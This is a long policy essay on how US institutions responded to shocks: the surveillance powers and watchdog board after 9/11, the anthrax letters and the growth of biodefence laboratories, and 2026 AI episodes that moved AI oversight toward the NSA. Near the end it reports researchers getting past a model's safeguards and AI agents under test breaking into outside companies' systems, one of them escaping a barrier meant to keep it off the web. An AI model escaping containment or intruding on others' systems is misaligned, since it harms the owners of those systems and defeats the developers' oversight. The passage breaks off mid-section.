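Trump fired two of the oversight board's Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, in January 2025. The chair was already due to leave, so only one member, a Republican, remained. The Record reported that the board could no longer open or close a project, although its staff could continue work the board had already approved. LeBlanc told Hendrix, in *Watching the Watchers*, that the remaining member could publish statements only in her own name.

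In May 2025 a federal judge ordered the government to reinstate both members, but the D.C. Circuit suspended that order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). The appeals court then waited for the Supreme Court to decide a similar case about the Federal Trade Commission. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that presidents may fire members of independent agencies (Law360, *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits*). The two members' case was still before the appeals court in November, when James (2026) argued in their favour in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*. They will probably lose unless the judges treat an advisory board differently from a regulator.

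### How far the powers have shrunk

Intelligence spending fits the ratchet effect. It fell by nearly a quarter in real terms between 2010 and 2015 but stayed about 70 per cent above its 1998 level, then rose again. The record of laws and institutions, which matters more to Higgs's argument, is mixed.

| Measure | Began | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Searches with delayed notice | October 2001 | In force; never had an expiry date |
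| Sharing between intelligence agents and prosecutors | October 2001 | Permanent since 2006 |
| Bulk phone records | October 2001, in secret | Ended in November 2015 |
| Section 215 | October 2001 | Expired in March 2020 |
| Homeland Security Department | November 2002 | Operating |
| Director of National Intelligence | December 2004 | Operating with a smaller staff |
| Section 702 | July 2008 | Expired in June 2026; collection can continue until March 2027 |

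Section 215 is an exception to the ratchet, because the law for new investigations went back to almost exactly what it had been. That took more than eighteen years, and the NSA had already given up the programme that made the section famous. The agencies value section 702 far more, so its future is a better test of the ratchet. Its temporary predecessor also expired, in February 2008, and five months later Congress replaced it with section 702, which was meant to last longer. If Congress renews section 702 this winter without a warrant rule, the expiry will have changed very little.

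Every power in the table that ended had an expiry date, had been exposed by a leak, or both. Expiry dates did not guarantee that a power would end, since Congress made most of the 2001 powers permanent at the first opportunity. But they gave opponents a vote without their having to organise one, and after 2013 opponents had evidence to use in it. The secret programme of October 2001 had no statutory expiry date, and the public could not object to it for four years.

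If someone used AI to carry out a serious attack, the equivalent of the Patriot Act would probably give security agencies powers they already wanted over AI companies and their users. Legislators could attach expiry dates and fund a watchdog in the same bill. The 2004 board shows the risk of putting such a watchdog in the White House, where critics fear that officials will mute CAISI's findings. Legal independence will also protect a watchdog less than it did in 2007. Congress could give an AI regulator's members fixed terms and balance the parties among them, but since June 2026 the president has been able to fire such members for disagreeing with him.

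## The anthrax letters, 2001: more biodefence laboratories and tighter rules

In September and October 2001, while Congress was debating the Patriot Act, somebody posted envelopes of powdered anthrax spores to news organisations and to two senators, Tom Daschle and Patrick Leahy. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The government responded by paying for far more research on dangerous germs and by regulating that research more strictly. The regulators gained strong legal powers but very little money, while the laboratories they regulated multiplied.

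### The FBI's conclusion

The letters arrived within weeks of September 11, and many people took them for a second attack by foreign terrorists. The FBI eventually decided that the spores came from the American biodefence programme itself, much as some of the harm from AI in 2026 came from safety tests. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, had acted alone. Ivins had helped develop an anthrax vaccine for soldiers and was in charge of producing spores for experiments. He had also advised the FBI in the first months of the investigation. He died of an overdose in July 2008, so no court tested the evidence against him.

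The scientific part of the case concerned a flask of spores that Ivins kept. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) quotes the department's claim that investigators had "conclusively determined" that a batch he created was the source. The FBI had asked the National Academies to check the science, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) found the link weaker than the department had claimed. The review committee agreed that the letters contained the Ames strain of anthrax, which laboratories around the world had shared, and that nobody had genetically engineered it. The genetic results were consistent with the flask being the source, but the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture, and the FBI had not rigorously explored that possibility.

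The committee could not say how skilled the attacker was either. Preparing the powder might have taken two or three days, or several months. The committee did not review the rest of the investigation and took no view on Ivins's guilt. The best-supported explanation is still that an insider sent the letters, but the case for it depends on the detective work as much as on the genetics.

### The money

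Federal spending on civilian biodefence rose from about $414 million in fiscal year 2001 to about $7.6 billion in 2005, roughly eighteen times as much. That exaggerates the lasting increase, because $2.5 billion of the 2005 total was a single payment into a fund for buying medicines over several years. *Avoiding the Plague*, by the defence think tank CSBA, starts from a larger base and puts the growth by 2007 at about 330 per cent after inflation. Even on that estimate, biodefence spending more than quadrupled in about six years, whereas intelligence spending took a decade to double.

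Most of the money went to civilian health agencies. In *Federal Agency Biodefense Funding, FY2013-FY2014*, Sell and Watson (2013) counted $78.8 billion in federal biodefence funding from 2001 through the proposed 2014 budget. The health department received about two thirds of it, Homeland Security 15 per cent and Defense 12 per cent, though the count leaves out programmes that protect only soldiers. In research, the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), part of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gained the most. Its biodefence budget rose from $42 million in 2001 to $1.66 billion in 2005. The White House (2004) said biodefence research had received the largest single increase of any initiative in NIH's history.

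Very little of this funding was meant to stop people from acquiring biological weapons. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* reports an estimate that such prevention received 2 per cent of the total.

Drug companies had little reason to develop treatments for diseases that hardly anyone catches, so the government offered to buy them. President Bush proposed Project BioShield in 2003, and Congress passed the Project BioShield Act in July 2004, having already set aside $5.6 billion to spend over ten years. The health department could now promise to buy a product up to eight years before delivery. It could also skip some of the usual contracting rules and peer review, and allow emergency use of unapproved products. The Congressional Research Service's *Project BioShield* points out that the faster procedures also reduced the potential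 for oversight.

Under the first BioShield contract, VaxGen, a small company, was to supply 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine for $879 million, but it missed a deadline and the department cancelled the contract in December 2006. By May 2011 the department had committed about $2.6 billion to other products against anthrax, smallpox, botulism and radiation. Congress had meanwhile taken back or redirected more than a quarter of the BioShield fund, partly to prepare for pandemic influenza.

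Officials made most of these decisions before the FBI suspected Ivins. Investigators had earlier pursued another scientist, Steven Hatfill, whom they later ruled out, according to the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The FBI began to concentrate on one Fort Detrick laboratory in 2005 and on Ivins in 2007. By then, the new programmes had staff, contracts and buildings under construction.

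### Laboratories that nobody counted

Biosafety level 3 laboratories are for work with germs, such as anthrax, that can spread through the air and cause serious or fatal disease. Level 4 laboratories are for the most dangerous germs, such as Ebola. For most of the previous fifty years only two American institutions had level 4 laboratories. By June 2009 seven were operating, and agencies and universities were planning or building seven more, one of them a replacement.

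The figures below come from *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. They cover laboratories registered with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the public health agency that regulates pathogens dangerous to people. The budget is for the CDC office that inspects these laboratories.

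| Year | Level 3 laboratories | People cleared for access | Inspectors | Budget ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 415 | 8,335 | 25 | 14.2 |
| 2005 | 782 | 9,603 | 29 | 13.5 |
| 2006 | 1,086 | 10,134 | 31 | 13.0 |
| 2007 | 1,176 | 10,473 | 27 | 14.3 |
| 2008 | 1,362 | 10,365 | 28 | 12.1 |

There was one inspector for every 17 laboratories in 2004 and one for every 49 in 2008. Some of the early growth in laboratory numbers may simply reflect registration, which became fully compulsory only in November 2003. Institutions could also count either a single room or a whole suite as one laboratory. But state public health departments, which have figures from before the main expansion, also increased their level 3 laboratories from 69 in 2001 to 139 in 2003.

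The table leaves out every laboratory that did not handle a pathogen on the government's list. GAO asked twelve federal agencies whether they tracked the total number of level 3 and level 4 laboratories in the country. None was responsible for doing so or knew the number. Each agency had built what it thought it needed with whatever money Congress provided, and GAO found no assessment of how many laboratories the country needed. In Britain, by contrast, new high-containment laboratories had to notify the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, and obtain its consent or a licence for some kinds of pathogen before starting work.

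### The 2002 law

A regulator already existed, as in the nuclear industry in 1979. After the Oklahoma City bombing, Congress told the health department to list "select agents", the pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health, and to regulate their transfer between laboratories. A laboratory that kept anthrax but never sent or received any did not have to register.

The Patriot Act made it a crime to possess such material in a type or quantity that no peaceful purpose justified. It also barred some people from handling select agents, including many with criminal records and some foreigners. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002 then closed the gap in registration:

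- Anyone who possesses, uses or transfers a select agent must register. The agriculture department received the same powers over diseases of animals and plants.
- The FBI checks every person who will have access.
- Laboratories must write security and safety plans, admit inspectors without warning, and report any theft, loss or release at once.
- Regulators can suspend or revoke a registration. An institution can face fines of up to $500,000 for each violation, and offenders can go to prison for up to five years.

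The regulators used these powers. By April 2009 the CDC had referred 48 institutions to the health department's inspector general, who had fined 13 of them about $2 million in all.

The main gap was that the law applied only to laboratories handling particular germs, so it did not cover a level 3 laboratory working only on West Nile virus. Intelligence officials told GAO that a determined scientist could easily carry a small sample of a select agent to an unregistered laboratory and grow more there.

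The background checks were also a weak defence against insiders. The FBI searched databases for criminal convictions, long involuntary stays in psychiatric hospitals, immigration problems and links to terrorism. Ivins, a government scientist for 28 years who received the Defense Department's highest civilian award in 2003, would probably have passed. Some laboratories added programmes to monitor their staff's reliability, but nobody had evaluated whether these worked.

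### A board that could only advise

The 2002 law controlled who could hold a pathogen but did not address what scientists might learn from one and publish. In 2004 a National Academies committee under the biologist Gerald Fink recommended a board to advise on "dual-use" research, legitimate work whose results somebody could also use to cause harm. The health secretary set up the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity that March. The board, which has up to 25 voting members from outside the government, first met in the summer of 2005, more than three and a half years after the letters.

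Miller's *New US board for biosecurity* reported at the time that the government had chosen voluntary guidelines over rules with penalties. The board takes up issues at the government's request, according to NIH's *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*. It cannot stop an experiment or a publication.

One of the board's first cases, in October 2005, concerned researchers who had rebuilt the influenza virus that caused the 1918 pandemic. According to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), the health secretary consulted the board shortly before the journal *Science* published the work. The members unanimously agreed that the benefits outweighed the risks and asked only for an accompanying editorial about security. Because the virus already existed, the board could advise on whether to publish the results but not on whether to do the experiment. In 2011 the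 board again reviewed finished experiments, this time two studies that had made bird flu spread between ferrets. It first advised leaving out the details, then reversed itself the following spring.

### Did more laboratories make people safer?

Critics argued that new laboratories created more places where an accident could happen, and that clearing more scientists increased the number of people who might do what the FBI said Ivins had done. Experts told GAO that any high-containment laboratory carries some risk and that the total rises as laboratories multiply, but nobody was responsible for finding out how fast. The risk of accidents probably depends on the number of laboratories and how well people run them, and registered level 3 laboratories more than tripled in four years. The risk from insiders depends more on the number of people with access, which rose by about a quarter.

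More than 750 microbiologists made a different complaint in March 2005, when they signed an open letter in Science saying that biodefence was drawing money and researchers away from diseases that mattered more to public health. NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005) replied that the biodefence money was additional, that the institute's other funding had grown by more than 50 per cent since 2000, and that the critics had examined grants from only four of its many review panels. NIAID had the stronger argument about funding, although its own figures show that the number of other research grants fell slightly after 2003.

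The case for the laboratories was that developing vaccines, tests and treatments for these diseases required handling the germs. Much of the work also helped against natural outbreaks. In 1998 only 12 of the 38 states that answered a survey had a public health laboratory at level 3. By 2009 all fifty states had one, so each could test suspicious samples itself. During the 2009 swine flu pandemic, officials used BioShield's emergency powers to release antiviral drugs and diagnostic kits. These real benefits justify having more laboratories but don't show how many more were needed, and GAO found that nobody was asking that question.

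The safety record since then looks good. The Federal Select Agent Program, run jointly by the CDC and the agriculture department, reported in 2024 that work with select agents in regulated laboratories had killed no laboratory workers since 2003 and had made nobody in the general public ill. For 2023, it recorded 215 laboratory reports of possible releases, one worker who fell ill but infected nobody else, and no thefts.

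This record is good evidence that routine accidents seldom hurt anyone, but it omits some accidents. In September 2009 a University of Chicago scientist died of plague from a weakened laboratory strain that was exempt from the rules, so the record excludes the death. The figures also depend on laboratories reporting their own mistakes. Texas A&M University failed to report workers' exposures to select agents in 2006, and experts told GAO that many minor incidents probably go unrecorded.

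We can learn even less from the record about rare disasters. If serious escapes happen at a constant rate, 22 years without one would still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with a rate of about one every seven years. Such escapes do happen, as in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease escaped from a laboratory site at Pirbright in England and infected cattle nearby. The absence of another deadly anthrax attack is equally weak evidence that the spending worked, since such attacks were also very rare before 2001.

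GAO repeated its main criticism in July 2014, after a series of safety lapses at the CDC's own laboratories. The federal government still had no body in charge of planning or overseeing high-containment laboratories, according to Safety+Health's *High-containment labs need oversight, GAO says*.

### Who could call their work defence

NIAID told its critics that the administration had already decided that "some entity", whether NIH, Defense or Homeland Security, would get the new biodefence funds. The money therefore went to organisations that could present research on dangerous germs as a defence against them, and civilian scientists could do this just as well as soldiers could. NIAID moved many of its existing anthrax and plague studies from its general microbiology budget to the biodefence budget and spent the savings on other diseases. Supporters of federal aid to education had used the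 word "defense" to similar effect in 1958. More than 80 per cent of the spending that Sell and Watson counted went to programmes that had other purposes besides biodefence.

The Army could make the same case, even after the FBI had traced the attack to an Army laboratory. In 2009, agencies were planning or building seven level 4 facilities. Three of them were at Fort Detrick, including a replacement for the Army institute's existing laboratory.

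It was harder to present inspectors as a defence against terrorists. In fiscal year 2005, the two offices that regulated select agents together had about $16 million, roughly 1 per cent of NIAID's biodefence budget. Scientists and officials could also describe inspection as an obstacle to defence. In 2010, two years after the FBI named Ivins, President Obama ordered stricter rules for the pathogens most open to deliberate misuse. One reason his order gives, in the text on CustomsMobile, is a concern that the cost and complexity of compliance "could discourage research".

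## The Claude Mythos model, April to July 2026: authority moves to the NSA

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced that its newest model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The model had hurt nobody, and Anthropic was not offering it to the public, but this was the first AI shock that visibly changed the roles of American agencies. Over the next three months President Trump put the director of the NSA in charge of deciding which AI models the government should examine early, and ordered the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. His administration also stopped CAISI, the civilian testing centre, from publishing its results.

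Like Sputnik, Mythos was a shock that demonstrated an ability without harming anyone, but it came from an American company that was warning the government about its own product. People feared that criminals or hostile states would obtain the model or soon have one like it.

### What the model could do

All large programs contain mistakes, some of which let an outsider crash a machine or take control of it. Finding these flaws used to take rare skill, so many remained for years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes thousands of serious flaws that Mythos Preview found within a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in common video software, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. In Linux,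 which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine. It did nearly all of this without human guidance.

Anthropic gave the model to about fifty organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, so that they could find and repair such flaws in their own software before attackers used them. By 2 June they had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), and the company was adding about 150 more organisations. Anthropic expected this to give defenders only a head start, because other developers would catch up before long.

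### Alarm at the Treasury

On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the biggest American banks to a meeting at short notice. The failure of any of these banks could endanger the whole financial system, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). Canadian regulators met their own banks that Friday. None of Anthropic's published examples concerned a bank's own systems, but banks depend on the same operating systems and browsers as everyone else. In one test, the model found a way for a hostile website to read data from another site, such as the visitor's bank. A flaw that many banks share could affect all of them in the same week.

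Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said on television that Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Later in April, Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* pointed out that no regulator could have required this caution and no government could have stopped a release. By then, unauthorised users had reportedly gained access to the model anyway. Just Security called for a regulator with the power to test a model and pause its release. California and New York had passed laws on the most advanced models, but they mainly required companies to disclose what they were doing.

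### CAISI in April and May

CAISI looked like the natural agency to take charge. It already tested models for dangerous cyber abilities, and Transformer reports that people in the field rate its technical staff among the best in Washington. But it had no settled leadership. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, after four days. Transformer attributes the removal partly to the administration's dislike of Anthropic. The Commerce Department, however, told The Daily Signal (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026) that it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities.

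His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and held senior posts at the Office of Naval Research, according to MeriTalk. Fall's credentials made him a reasonable choice, though his background was in managing government science and he lacked Burns's experience building AI models.

The May agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI added to earlier ones with Anthropic and OpenAI, so CAISI could expect early access to models from all the leading American developers. Commerce then removed the description of the new agreements from its website without explanation. By contrast, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) publicises agreements the defence department reached in May with eight AI companies to run their products on its classified networks.

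### What Executive Order 14409 changed

Trump signed the order on 2 June. The official text, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), divides the work unevenly. It creates a category called the "covered frontier model", an AI model whose cyber abilities pass a threshold that officials set through classified tests. It also creates a clearinghouse where government and industry can share and fix the flaws that AI finds.

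| Task | In charge | Consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Classified tests and the framework for early access | Treasury, NSA, CISA | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, NIST |
| Deciding which models are covered | NSA director | National Cyber Director, White House science adviser, CISA, other defence officials |

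The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the part of the Homeland Security Department that protects civilian networks, and the National Cyber Director is a White House official. The order gives NIST, which contains CAISI, only one role, as one of several bodies that those designing the tests are to consult. It does not mention CAISI or require the NSA director to consult NIST about which models are covered.

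Developers may ask the government whether a model is covered. If it is, they may give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", and they can help choose those partners. Because this limited release comes first, the public might wait much longer than 30 days.

An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days for the government's examination. Trump had planned to sign it in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (SiliconANGLE, *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order*, 2026). The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) attributes much of this to David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as the president's AI adviser in March and who dropped his opposition once the period was shortened. Little else changed, and Pompilio's *White House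 Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) found the final text nearly identical to a draft that had leaked on 22 May. The lobbying seems to have shortened the examination without changing who would conduct it.

The order also bars officials from using this part of it to impose "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of new models. Because the clause begins "Nothing in this section", it doesn't limit the powers officials already have under other laws, which they used on Anthropic ten days later.

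The NSA gained a formal decision and a seat, but no new money has been announced. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing funds, and that the Treasury had not specifically requested money to run the clearinghouse in the next fiscal year. The decision covers only cyber abilities, so it would not apply to a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens, or to one whose only danger was that it was hard to control. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) concluded within days that AI safety was not the centrepiece of the policy.

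Trump enlarged the NSA's role eight weeks after the Mythos announcement, when the bill to put CAISI into law had not yet reached a committee vote. This fits well with Zegart's argument that presidents can strengthen security agencies without waiting for Congress.

### The order to adopt AI faster

Three days later Trump signed a second document, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It ordered the defence department and the intelligence agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals without delay". They had 120 days to change their purchasing rules so that their staff would no longer have to wait for models the public could already use. They also had to plan secure computing centres, a test range, and a reserve of outside AI experts. The NSA director had a part in five of these tasks. Trump addressed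 the memorandum to fifteen officials, not including the commerce secretary, who oversees CAISI.

The memorandum does contain safety duties. Agencies must make sure that their AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and the memorandum defines each word. Controllability, for instance, means being able to monitor and correct a system. The NSA and the director of national intelligence must produce standard methods for testing AI, and agencies must prioritize research on making it more dependable. AI safety researchers outside government want much the same things, and military commanders have good reason to want them too, because a weapon that doesn't follow instructions is useless to them.

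The defence department also had 90 days to update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, and must then review it every year. Trump asked for an update that would ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". He did not say whether the department should keep its requirement for human judgment over the use of force.

Under the memorandum, no company may have the ability, without the government's approval, to switch off, degrade or substantially alter an AI system that the armed forces rely on. As far as the law allows, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

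Few readers doubted that Trump meant Anthropic. The company had refused to drop two limits from its defence contract, which barred the use of its models in lethal autonomous weapons and in mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and in February it declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk". A federal judge later found the label to be an unconstitutional abuse of power, though an appeals court declined in April to suspend it for the time being. *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, by the former officials Nguyen and Horowitz, connects the contract rules to this dispute.

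They disagree more about how much else had changed. Michael Horowitz, who worked on military AI policy in Biden's Pentagon, finds "more continuity than change" between the memorandum and the Biden directive it replaced, because both make commanders responsible for how they use AI. Vinh Nguyen, the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, emphasises a change in who tests advanced models. Under Biden, the models went to NIST for voluntary tests. Now the security agencies will run their own tests and write the standards into their contracts.

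EPIC, a privacy group, is harsher in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). It points out that Biden's directive came with a framework that banned some uses of AI and set minimum precautions for others, and that Trump's has no equivalent. This criticism doesn't refute Horowitz's point about accountability, but a general duty to obey the law is easier to satisfy than a list of banned uses. A replacement may be coming, because the memorandum also calls for a new policy on governing these systems, along with a classified annex.

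Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the result as a shift to "speed of adoption first". That seems fair, though the armed forces are supposed to test what they adopt. The memorandum removes the outsider who might check those tests.

### CAISI stops publishing

On 9 June the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out the June order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed the story and described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should learn.

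Some secrecy may be justified, because a detailed report on what a model can do to a power grid could help attackers. But CAISI's reports had also covered things that developers and customers needed to know, such as security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

Senator Ted Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, made that argument in a letter of 26 June to the National Cyber Director and the White House science adviser, reproduced in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026). Budd praised the NSA's "world-class cybersecurity expertise" and wanted the two agencies to work together, with CAISI publishing where possible. He argued for openness as a way to beat China, and did not ask for CAISI to have any power over companies.

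The letter also shows how loosely Trump's lawyers drafted the order. The order mentions the threshold for covered models and the sharing of test results in one sentence, then gives "such a determination" to the NSA director. Most readers took this to mean the decision about which models are covered, but Budd understood it as the decision about when to share results with developers. If he is right, the NSA also controls what companies learn from the tests of their own products.

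CAISI did not resume its reports. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Fall resigned in July after three months in the job. The head of NIST took over as acting director. In August members of Congress began asking about the missing reports, according to ABC News.

### Nineteen days without Fable

On 9 June Anthropic released two models built on the same underlying system. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyber-attacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only selected partners could use it, for defence. On the evening of 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those in the United States and the company's own employees. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it cut off all customers from both models.

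In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited a fear that the models could reach intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models* (2026), which drew on Reuters. The immediate cause was a report from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that Amazon's chief executive called Bessent, the White House asked the NSA to check, and the NSA confirmed that someone could remove the safeguards.

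Anthropic disputed how much this mattered. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day, the company complained that the letter gave no details and that applying this standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a later Anthropic post, reported that eight models, several of them older and weaker, could all reproduce the most worrying result in Amazon's report. If so, blocking Fable 5 only denied attackers what they could get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but its claim was specific and the government could have tested it.

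CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before and after Anthropic improved them, and Anthropic reports that the centre's researchers agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". The NSA's finding and CAISI's could both be correct, since even very good safeguards can have a gap. Officials needed to know how much harm the gap allowed, compared with models already on the market. CAISI could no longer publish, so the public learned its opinion from Anthropic, the company CAISI was supposed to be checking.

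That opinion had little influence on the decision in any case. Transformer lists the participants in the decision as Bessent, Lutnick, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross and several White House aides. Fall met Anthropic and administration officials for technical talks the following Monday. Bessent and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles then pressed Commerce to find a way to restore the models.

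A White House official denied in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic played a part. The official said the administration's "hands were tied", but conceded that poor communication had made both disputes worse. Amazon's report and the NSA's check give the government a plausible motive even without the quarrel. Still, the government was unlikely to give much benefit of the doubt to a company that had just fought the Pentagon in court.

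On 26 June Lutnick allowed about a hundred approved American organisations to use Mythos 5 again, but Fable 5 remained unavailable. Capacity's *Fable 5 return imminent as Trump administration softens stance* (2026) reported three days later that the Pentagon and the NSA had yet to sign off on it. The June order gave neither of them a veto over a public release, yet the release still awaited their approval. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

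In return, Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, provide staff and computing power to help with the testing, and share its reports on attackers before publishing them. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the settlement a "fragile truce".

### The delay to GPT-5.6

OpenAI limited the release of its GPT-5.6 models without being ordered to. On 26 June it released them to a small group of partners, whose names it had given to the government, and said officials had asked it to start this way. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said he had wanted an open launch. The administration agreed to a general release on 8 July, twelve days later. According to Transformer, CAISI again had only a marginal role.

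OpenAI was complying with a request for early access before any rules for it existed, as officials had until 1 August to design the framework. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the request was voluntary in name only, because OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) had already described the export controls as effectively a licensing regime. The comparison to licensing seems accurate, because a company that must ask before releasing a product, and waits for approval, effectively needs a licence.

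### Capture or overdue oversight

One interpretation of these months is that the security side took over a civilian job. CAISI had the testing agreements and some of the best specialists in government, but by the end of July it had no permanent director, no published reports and no formal role in choosing which models to examine. The NSA had gained that role. It also has a motive that CAISI does not, since early access to a model that finds hidden flaws might give its hackers a month's start on everyone else. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use the review period to probe models for offensive as well as defensive uses.

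Another explanation for the NSA's role is that some agency had to take it on. In April, Anthropic, a private company, decided alone who could use a tool that might break most of the world's software, and critics of many kinds found that intolerable. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block an unsafe release, and the Center for American Progress concedes that another administration might have treated Mythos the same way. Few agencies were able to help. The Brennan Center reports that CISA had lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, and that the Treasury knows about threats to banks but little about AI. The NSA had escaped deep cuts, despite a political purge of its leadership in 2025. Its analysts know which flaws foreign spies already exploit and have the clearances to compare a model's discoveries with that knowledge.

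Britain is the best evidence against the stronger version of this argument, that only a secret agency has the skills. Transformer notes that the documents Anthropic and OpenAI published about Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6 list several weaknesses that UK AISI found, but none from CAISI. A civilian body can evidently do this work if it has enough people and money, and CAISI had little of either. But UK AISI has ties to the intelligence services. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA.

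"Capture" also overstates the NSA's role. There is no sign that the agency lobbied to silence CAISI or remove Burns, and the officials who argued over Fable 5 came mostly from the Treasury, Commerce and the White House. The power used to stop a model belonged to Commerce, which the 2 June order had treated as an adviser. The NSA supplied the finding that the others acted on. Halperin's observation that presidents depend on agencies for their facts seems to describe the NSA's position better than "capture" does. CAISI's silence made it less likely that anyone would publicly contradict the facts the NSA supplied.

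Throughout the episode, officials restricted public access to AI while expanding the state's, and both interpretations have to account for this. In one week of June, Trump ordered security agencies to adopt the best models without delay, and the Commerce Department took one of those models away from everyone else. When the controls loosened, the version with fewer safeguards came back first, for approved organisations, and the safer public version came back last. This pattern makes sense if the danger depends on who uses the model, since officials can vet a hundred organisations but not millions of customers. It makes less sense if the danger is that the AI might behave badly no matter who uses it.

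The arrangement sometimes inconvenienced the security agencies too. In June, GovConWire relayed a report that parts of the NSA had lost access to Mythos.

### The unpublished framework

The administration finished its framework for covered models in August and kept it from the public. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* found it still unpublished on 10 September. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, sued under the Freedom of Information Act and received 132 pages within days. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the pages revealed very little. In November the National Cyber Director's office declined to produce the key documents, despite an agreement with the group, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

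Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training models to pass them and attackers from studying them. There is less obvious reason to keep the rules secret. The Center for American Progress imagines a president who, before an election, names his own party's national committee a trusted partner but not the other party's, without anyone outside the government being able to find out. The order also left the limits on how agencies may use the models they receive to the secret framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA may spend its 30 days with a new model looking for flaws that it intends to keep to itself.

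## AI agents break into outside systems, July to December 2026: a voluntary accord and its task force

While officials were still writing the secret framework for covered models, AI agents began accidentally breaking into real organisations' computers. By the end of September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all acknowledged that models being tested had entered outside systems. This shock was much more like Three Mile Island than Sputnik, because no foreign state or criminal was behind the break-ins and the companies responsible were subject to American law.

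The 1979 accident strengthened a regulator, but in 2026 the American government accepted a voluntary pledge from the companies and asked the director of national intelligence to follow up on it.

### What happened

An OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. According to *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026), OpenAI disclosed in August that the model had got past an internal barrier meant to keep it off the web.

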